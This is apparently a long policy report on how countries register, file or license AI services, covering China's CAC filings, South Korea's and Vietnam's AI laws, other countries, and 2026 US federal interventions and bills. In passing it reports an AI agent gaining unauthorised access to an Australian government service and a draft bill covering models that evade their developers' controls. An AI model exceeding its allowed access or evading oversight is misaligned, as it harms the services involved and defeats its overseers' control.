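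A model would need a true rate of about 92% to be fairly sure of reaching the 90% mark on a random test of 1,000 questions. If its true rate were exactly 90%, it would fail nearly half the time.

For a text-only service, the provider must manually review 5,600 sampled items, which takes about 93 hours per round if each takes one minute. It must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and refresh the question banks monthly. A small provider has nearly as much of this work as a large one, although the number of staff who monitor the service can depend on its scale. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which helped to draft the standard, can all spread the work over far more users than a start-up can.

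CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter provisions, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often. That doubt seems strongest for duties that an outsider can hardly verify, such as obtaining consent for personal information in training data. Refusal rates are easier to verify, since a reviewer can check them in an afternoon.

### How many services have gone through

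The latest totals are in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice of 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed local registration. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were completed in September and October.

By the end of 2025 there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations had more than doubled in ten months, while filings had grown by two thirds. Registration, the lighter procedure, is becoming the usual route to market, as one would expect when developers can choose among so many filed services.

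Beijing is well ahead of most of the country in registered AI applications. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported 147 in January, and 界面's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 352 by 19 November, including 106 new ones.

These totals do not show how many services should be listed but are not. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products. That is over six times the number of services on the two lists combined, though the campaign also covered other breaches.

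### User numbers and human-like services

China's rules for AI companions do use size. These rules, the Interim Measures on human-like interactive services, took effect on 15 July 2026. 南方都市报's *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026) quotes their definition of such services as those that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. This covers a virtual friend but normally not a bot that tracks parcels.

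The full list of triggers appears in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions
- new technology brings about a major change in the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
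- there is a security risk that could affect national security or the public interest
- the authorities specify another situation

The user thresholds are the same as in the December 2025 draft, which 环球网 reproduced. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches a user threshold. A studio with 3,000 users must therefore have already done one assessment, and must do another when it reaches 100,000 monthly users. The thresholds are easy to mistake for an exemption for small services, especially in summaries that mention only the numbers.

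The article requires a report but does not require approval of that report before launch. A companion app still needs the ordinary generative AI filing or registration. The CAC's notice for September and October includes one human-like service among the new filings.

The rules are less clear about who must do the assessment when one company supplies the model and another designs the character. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the rules for defining their main concepts loosely and leaving the position of the regulated companies unsettled. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Until the CAC clarifies this, the studio whose name is on the app should expect to be responsible.

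### Agents on phones

The most specific Chinese rules on AI agents in 2026 concern devices. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports an industry ministry notice of 6 November on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. The notice calls for risk assessments and changes the tests devices undergo before connecting to the telecoms network. It also requires a plan, an expert evaluation and consultation before a manufacturer upgrades the agent on devices already in use.

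China already requires a network access licence for phones, so these checks are part of an actual licensing process. People's Daily Online headlined its 2026 article *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* ("Agents pre-installed on phones will need a permit to start work"). The burden falls on device manufacturers. App developers are affected mainly because the ministry wants them to declare whether agents may operate their apps.

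The device rules do not cover an agent that a small firm offers through a website. If the agent generates content for the public, it goes through the same filing or registration as a chatbot. Seven national guidance documents published in July 2026, GB/Z 185-2026, describe identity codes for agents and ways for them to find and work with one another, according to the newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026). "GB/Z" documents are advisory, so they do not make registration compulsory.

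### Whether filing is a licence by another name

Under Chinese law, the filing requirement for AI services is not a licensing requirement. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not let central government departments create licences through their own rules, and the 2023 Measures are departmental rules. The Measures also mention licences separately, requiring providers to obtain any needed under other laws.

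The wording of Article 17 supports the same conclusion. The draft required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a service. The final Chinese text requires them only to "carry out" an assessment under the relevant state rules, and omits the word "before". Library of Congress (2023) summarises the final article as a duty to "apply to the CAC", which is closer to the draft.

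In practice, however, the generative AI filing works as a licence for a developer planning a launch. A company with its own model submits it for examination, has to meet numerical pass marks, and cannot show users the required number until the CAC completes the filing. This closely fits the 2003 law's definition of a licence as permission for a specific activity, granted after an authority has examined an application. Algorithm filing does not work as a licence. Local registration falls somewhere between the two, because the app's developer avoids the central review only by relying on a model that has passed it.

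Whether the process is called a filing or a licence still matters to applicants. An authority deciding on a licence normally has 20 working days, which it can extend by ten, and must give written reasons for a refusal and explain how to challenge it. Filings in Beijing take two months on average, which is longer than that limit. A company whose filing stalls has no comparable deadline to rely on, so it may face the burden of a licence without the legal protections that Chinese licence applicants have.

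Some Chinese scholars support checks before launch on safety grounds. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues in CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) that uniform approval ensures basic security before a service reaches users and keeps faulty services off the market. Wang was discussing a wider draft on internet services, but the same reasoning applies to AI filings. Dong and Wang Bin also want human-like services to undergo a risk evaluation in advance.

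The human rights organisation HRIC objects to what such controls enforce, arguing in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The standard supports that criticism, since at least 400 of the 2,000 questions in the main test bank must concern "socialist core values". It also supports Wang Limei's case, because the same tests cover privacy, discrimination and dangerous medical errors. A reviewer can hold back a service for either kind of failure.

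The draft that Wang Limei discussed, a 2026 revision of the *互联网信息服务管理办法*, would openly require approval for a much wider range of services. Article 8 would forbid anyone to provide internet information services in China without approval from the telecoms authority. The CAC took comments on the draft until 2 August. 第一财经 reports that it also has a new section on services that use AI. The revision would be an administrative regulation, which ranks above the 2023 Measures, so it could lawfully create a licence. But the approval would concern the right to run an online service at all, and a developer with its own model would still have to complete the CAC's filing for the model.

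## South Korea and other countries: different triggers, and countries with none

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has three kinds of trigger: a compute threshold for the largest models, a list of sensitive uses, and revenue and user thresholds for foreign companies. It has no general register of AI systems and no pre-launch review like China's. Operators mostly have to inform users and keep records, and a few must report to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

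### Who is an operator in South Korea

The Act covers "AI business operators", which Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides into developers and businesses that use AI in what they offer. A firm can be the second kind without training a model. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that connects another company's language model to its customer service chatbot. A company does not become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with AI.

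Whether a business is covered depends on whether it "provides" AI, which is unclear in some cases. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example from the lawyer Kang Ji-won. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI. It would then not have to tell applicants about the AI, and they would hardly know to challenge its result. Kang said only that the wording leaves room for this argument, not that the law exempts the bank. The EU's definition of a deployer leaves less room for it because the definition depends on using a system professionally, not on providing it to anyone.

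For a small operator, the main duty is transparency. A business that offers generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that it uses AI and label generated output. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an on-screen notice can be enough while the output stays inside the service, but images, video or audio that users can download or share need clearer labels. Many firms are unsure how to comply. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency.

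### "High-impact" uses

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, lists ten areas in which a system can be high-impact:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan decisions
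- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add areas by decree. To qualify, a system must be used in a listed area and have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights.

Operators check before launch whether their system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, they need a risk management plan, human oversight, safeguards for users and a way to explain results. Kang finds it unclear exactly what the list of high-impact uses covers. It names loan assessments but not insurance pricing or automated investing, and hiring but not later decisions about staff. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would add the assignment of work and personnel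 management. Having a person make the decision doesn't settle whether a system is high-impact. If an employee consults an AI score before refusing a loan, somebody still has to work out how much the score counted.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 created a different kind of confirmation, which marks AI products that public buyers should consider first. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) covers the decree behind it. The confirmation is a sales advantage, and firms that do not sell to the state can ignore it.

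### The 10^26 criterion and the models it covers

The Act's safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in California and New York, and do not depend on revenue. The decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential for a broad impact on fundamental rights. A model could therefore exceed the compute threshold without being covered, and a covered model could presumably drop out once newer models overtake it.

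An operator inside the class has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the operator may have to report the results to the ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system in this class can also be high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

The class is quite possibly empty. In September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to. The ministry does not seem to have named a covered model since. The three models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 in May 2026 are the obvious candidates, but an outside estimate of compute doesn't show whether they meet the other two conditions. One of the bills that 안 describes, from August 2026, would let the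 state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, so developers would at least know their status.

### Local representatives, fines and the grace period

The Act reaches conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign operator with no address or office in the country must also appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four tests:

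- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- at least one million users a day in Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order from the ministry

The first test can catch companies that do little AI business, such as a foreign hotel chain whose Korean guests book through a chatbot. The second can catch small companies because, as the International Trade Administration summarises it, the test does not limit AI revenue to sales in Korea. A company with 30 staff and $7 million in worldwide AI sales could need a representative even if it had only a few hundred Korean customers. That is hard to reconcile with IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion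 piece on the draft decree, which argues that the thresholds shield "all but the largest global tech giants".

이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists three tasks for the representative: submitting the safety results for the largest models, asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the safety measures for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and current. The representative can be a person or a company of any nationality but needs an address or office in Korea and, in practice, fluent Korean. The operator must give the ministry the representative's contact details and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the violation as the operator's own.

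A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a flat fine of 20 million won, about $13,000, whether it is the first violation or the third. The Act caps fines at 30 million won. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only two other grounds for a fine: failing to give users advance notice and disobeying a corrective order. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the 20 million won fine is 0.002% of revenue, and a competent representative could easily cost more.

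The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it generally defers investigations and these fines, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties have applied since January 2026, and the grace period could end as early as January 2027, so an operator that has put off its notices and labels may have only weeks left.

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too burdensome or too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticizes its "process-heavy reporting" and broad definitions that cover ordinary tools, while the IAPP piece calls the framework largely an empty shell. Both have a point, because the Act's scope is wide enough to include a shop's chatbot and its sanctions are too small to worry a large company.

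A separate Korean duty under consumer law has a similar name. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that the competition authority will require qualifying overseas platforms to appoint a representative by 21 January. The threshold is one million monthly users. A service that a million Koreans each open once a month averages only about 33,000 users a day, so it could reach this threshold while remaining far below the daily-user threshold in the AI Basic Act.

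### Vietnam: classify, then notify

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires more of small firms. Under the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), every provider must classify its system as high-risk, medium-risk or low-risk before putting it into service. A system is high-risk if it could cause significant damage to life, health, rights or national interests, and medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk. A provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system must send its classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before launch, and keep a file to support it.

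The medium level makes this much broader than the EU's register, because an ordinary public chatbot may fall into it. Labelling the chatbot clearly, so that nobody is confused, probably wouldn't lower its risk level. Article 11 already requires providers to make users aware that they are interacting with AI, so few chatbots would reach the medium level if labelling were enough to avoid it.

The law has no compute, revenue or staff threshold for notification, and the number of users is only one factor in the classification. The provider does not need approval or have to wait for an answer after notifying the authorities, but they can later demand a new classification or suspend the system.

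High-risk systems face something closer to a licence. Each needs a conformity assessment, and Article 13 makes the result a condition for using the system. Most providers may do the assessment themselves, but a registered or recognised outside body must first certify any system on a list drawn up by the prime minister. Small firms and start-ups get help with the cost, free sample documents and self-assessment tools.

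A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam, and if the system needs outside certification, a commercial presence or authorised representative there. Unlike in South Korea, these requirements apply regardless of revenue or number of users. If a high-risk system causes damage, its deployer must compensate the victim even when everyone followed the rules, and can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field.

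### India's two-week permission rule, and Brazil's bill

India briefly came closest to a general licence. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users.

Start-ups objected at once. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could describe all of them, and young companies often release rough versions to learn from their first users. The advisory set no criteria for permission and no deadline for a reply. Within days the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said the rule was for large platforms, not start-ups, but the text contained no such exemption. A replacement on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable output. The original also had a weak legal basis, because it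 interpreted the due diligence rules for online intermediaries, which do not set up a licensing scheme for AI. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing law.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 follows the EU more closely. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it is not yet law. The Senate's text bans some uses, requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, and provides for a public database of those systems. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of turnover per violation. Any amendments by the Chamber would go back to the Senate, so a small firm has little reason to build a compliance programme around the present wording. Brazil's data protection law already covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the country, and gives those people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions.

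### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

None of these three countries has a general AI register or licence. That does not mean that an AI firm never registers anything there.

In the United Kingdom, existing regulators apply existing laws to AI. A hiring tool that disadvantages women can breach the Equality Act 2010, whether or not it uses AI. Diagnostic software may count as a medical device, in which case the manufacturer must register it with the medicines regulator before selling it. Most British firms that decide how to use personal data pay a yearly fee to the data protection authority and appear on its public register. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

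Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, compels businesses to do very little. It expects them to cooperate with government policy, and it lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance, but it contains no fines. Binding duties come from other laws, chiefly those on personal data, copyright and particular industries.

Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents from January 2026, and on a testing toolkit called AI Verify. Its data protection law is compulsory, as is registering most medical software with the Health Sciences Authority. In all three countries, a small firm's obligations depend on what its product does, much as in the EU, but they are spread across several laws.

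### Australia's planned regulator

Australia belonged with these countries until recently. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government preferred existing law to new general rules. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service for Medicare statistics. On 10 November, the government announced a plan for an AI safety regulator and new duties for frontier developers. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists these duties as risk assessments, incident reports, security controls, outside evaluation of models and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks.

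The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Whether this amounts to a licence depends on whether a company must satisfy the regulator before it operates or can only be punished afterwards, and that detail is still to come. The trigger is also vague. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. It also reports that the government has set no date for the bill. A firm that only builds on such models would seem to fall outside the plan.

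The scope could still grow. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) describes a rapid review with 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

### What to find out before serving users abroad

A small operator with users in another country should check whether that country's law applies to foreign suppliers and, if so, whether it also requires them to have a local representative. For example, a foreign firm with 200 Korean users must give them the same notices as a Korean firm would, but it is too small to need a representative.

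The demand for a representative can also come from a law that has nothing to do with AI, as the right-hand column shows.

| Country | Reach over foreign suppliers | Local representative |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, if conduct abroad affects Korean users or the market | If the operator meets any of the four tests |
| Vietnam | AI law, for foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam | Contact point for high-risk systems; representative or commercial presence if outside certification is compulsory |
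| India | Rules for online platforms | Resident officers, for social media with more than 5 million registered users |
| United Kingdom | Data protection law, for firms that offer services to people there or monitor them | Usually, under data protection law; exception for occasional, low-risk processing |
| Japan | Data protection law | Under company law, for foreign companies that do business there continuously |
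| Singapore | Data protection law | None specific to AI |

Suppose the six-person firm from the earlier examples sells its hiring tool online to employers in Seoul, Hanoi and London. In South Korea the tool is probably high-impact, but the firm needs no representative while its AI revenue stays below 10 billion won. In Vietnam the firm must first classify the tool, and if it is high-risk, the firm would need at least a contact point there. In the United Kingdom the firm has no AI register to join, but it will probably need a British representative from its first customer because it regularly handles job applicants' personal data.

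## Permission before release: licensing in US federal practice and in current proposals

No federal statute requires an American developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before release.

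### The case for a licence, and where it is weak

Licensing was already a serious proposal in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models can acquire dangerous abilities nobody expected, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that such abilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of the standards, with licensing as the strictest option. They also acknowledged that regulation could end up serving established companies.

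Guha, Lawrence and colleagues were more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, first circulated the same year. They concluded that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all face problems of technical and institutional feasibility. They also warned against rules that do not match the harm they are supposed to prevent. For instance, licensing the largest models would not stop a small hiring tool from discriminating.

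The best reason to act before release is that some harms cannot be undone. A fine does not help people who have died in an epidemic, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its parameters. This argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. A check at release may also come too late. Several of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 involved models still in testing, which a licence to release would not have covered.

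Waiting also has a cost, and much of the disagreement about licensing arises because people have different disasters in mind. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $100 million in lost sales and delayed use. If the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 billion, the property damage figure in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, the review has to prevent one disaster for every ten models it delays to be worth the cost. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, preventing one for every 10,000 models is enough.

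Licensing also assumes that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the Senate in September that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, draws the same lesson from social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. Financial incentives are another reason, because a developer keeps the revenue from an early release but bears only part of any damage.

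But distrust of developers does not justify trusting the licensing authority. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point designed with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration. The more familiar objection is capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress acknowledged this danger, stating that new requirements should not bar new entrants. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the danger is fairly minor, because a newcomer that can pay roughly $140 million for computing can probably also pay for a licence application.

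Established companies can also use their influence to weaken the rules. A recent example is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers, which Bot Mutiny describes in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*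 (2026).

Licensing assumes that an authority can judge a model competently and in time, and this is its least supported premise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The bipartisan bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 reflects the same gap, because it would have tested models partly to learn how to regulate them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before marketing them. One purpose of the testing, according to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of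 2025* (2025), was to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight.

However, the government already has some experience with testing models before release. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test theirs since 2024. The institute sees this as a reason to keep testing voluntary. It could equally suggest that mandatory testing is feasible, although a test that decides whether a company may sell its product requires firmer evidence than one used only for advice.

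Some legislators prefer an emergency power to a licence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such a power avoids delaying every release, but it helps only if the government notices the danger in time and shutting down the model is still enough to stop it.

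### What the government did in June 2026

The Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates its change of position to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced models. It set up a clearinghouse for the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to cooperate on fixing software flaws. It also called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in a leaked draft.

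The government went much further before anyone had put the order into practice. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on both models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because an online seller cannot easily check every user's citizenship. Access returned on 1 July.

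Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. No published order required this. OpenAI agreed under pressure from the administration, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest product two weeks earlier.

The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the government was still refusing to release information about it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety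 auditors.

### Whether this is a licensing system

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, and the Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security, another legal publication, notes by contrast that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration could not lawfully have created either without a statute, and Just Security expects courts to stop any attempt to do so.

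The framework is not formally a licence, because a developer that released a model without following it would not break any law created by the order.

Export control, by contrast, is itself a licensing system. Once the government controls an item, an exporter may need a licence to send it abroad or share it with foreigners. The June directive therefore had, or at least claimed, the statutory basis that the order lacked. Americans also lost access to the models, although the directive's terms did not extend to them.

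The OpenAI case is better evidence for Lawfare's conclusion, since the government got what it wanted without issuing a formal order. A court can strike down an unlawful demand only if somebody challenges it, and a company has good reasons not to sue the government that may decide what happens to its next model. Just Security can therefore be right about the law even if Lawfare is right about what developers have to do in practice.

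"System" is the more doubtful word. The public evidence is two interventions in one month, with different instruments, followed by a framework that outsiders cannot read. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, who called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan also said the government had not hired the experts it needed. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have cleared later models, asked for changes to them or left their developers alone. Lawfare's description would fit well if the framework set criteria and developers always waited for an answer. "Occasional veto" would be more accurate if most developers gave the government early access and then released on the date they had planned.

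For an applicant, an informal veto is in some ways worse than a licensing requirement. A licensing statute would normally name the official who decides, the grounds for refusal, the time allowed and the court that hears appeals. As far as the public knows, the framework specifies none of these. China's filing system has a similar weakness, though its applicants know the pass marks.

A developer could challenge a federal licensing statute as a prior restraint on speech, because it would require official approval before a model is published. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. If it does, the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests that Congress would need to guarantee a prompt licensing decision and prompt review by a judge. The court struck down Maryland's film licensing scheme because it guaranteed neither. Deadlines for the regulator could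 therefore determine whether a licensing law survives in court, as well as how much it costs developers.

### Three bills and who would decide

Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. Targeted News Service dates the bill to 3 December 2026. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

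The SAFE AI Act is sponsored by representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, of whom only Maloy is a Republican. The outline they published in November included civil penalties and, in Jacobs's words, "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally, which addresses the weakness of checking models only at release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

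Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. The table compares these bills with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Models it covers | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
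| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | Government can block only for an imminent risk of the listed kinds |

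Approval and a power to block differ largely in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas under a blocking power it goes on sale unless the regulator steps in. A regulator with too few staff would therefore delay releases if approval were required, and miss dangerous models if it only had a power to block.

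Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluator that finds an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Bot Mutiny adds that developers could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

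The clearest treatment of small developers is in the original U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support. It starts at 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- a frontier developer trains a model above the compute threshold and has basic duties to publish information and report incidents
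- a large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit
- a very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and a licensed organisation must assess whether its safeguards are adequate

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, a supporter said that tying the rules to large investments would let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". That is true of the six-person firm, which trains nothing on this scale. But a developer must meet both financial tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion and sold only $40 million of services in three years would still be an ordinary frontier developer. It would not have to publish a framework, even if it had one of the most capable models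 in the world. The July bill's "large" category would still include companies with less revenue than those subject to New York's fuller duties under its present law. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would be "large" under the bill, while New York's fuller duties start above $500 million in annual revenue.

The July text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the official must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Greater efficiency lets developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold.

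Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for small developers in the MONITOR or SAFE AI bills. Whether the bills would cover small developers depends largely on how each defines an advanced or frontier model. A definition based on compute alone would exclude nearly all small firms, while one based on capabilities could include a small developer that had found an unusually efficient way to train its models.

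The bills also differ from earlier drafts in leaving stronger state laws in place. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Bullock thought it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of that ban. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with a similar override of state laws. None of the three current bills contains such an override, so a developer with federal approval could still have to make the filing New York requires.

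None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Licensing the auditor instead of the developer

The licensing scheme in the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers auditors rather than developers. An organisation that wants to assess the largest developers must apply to the Under Secretary with a plan of its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

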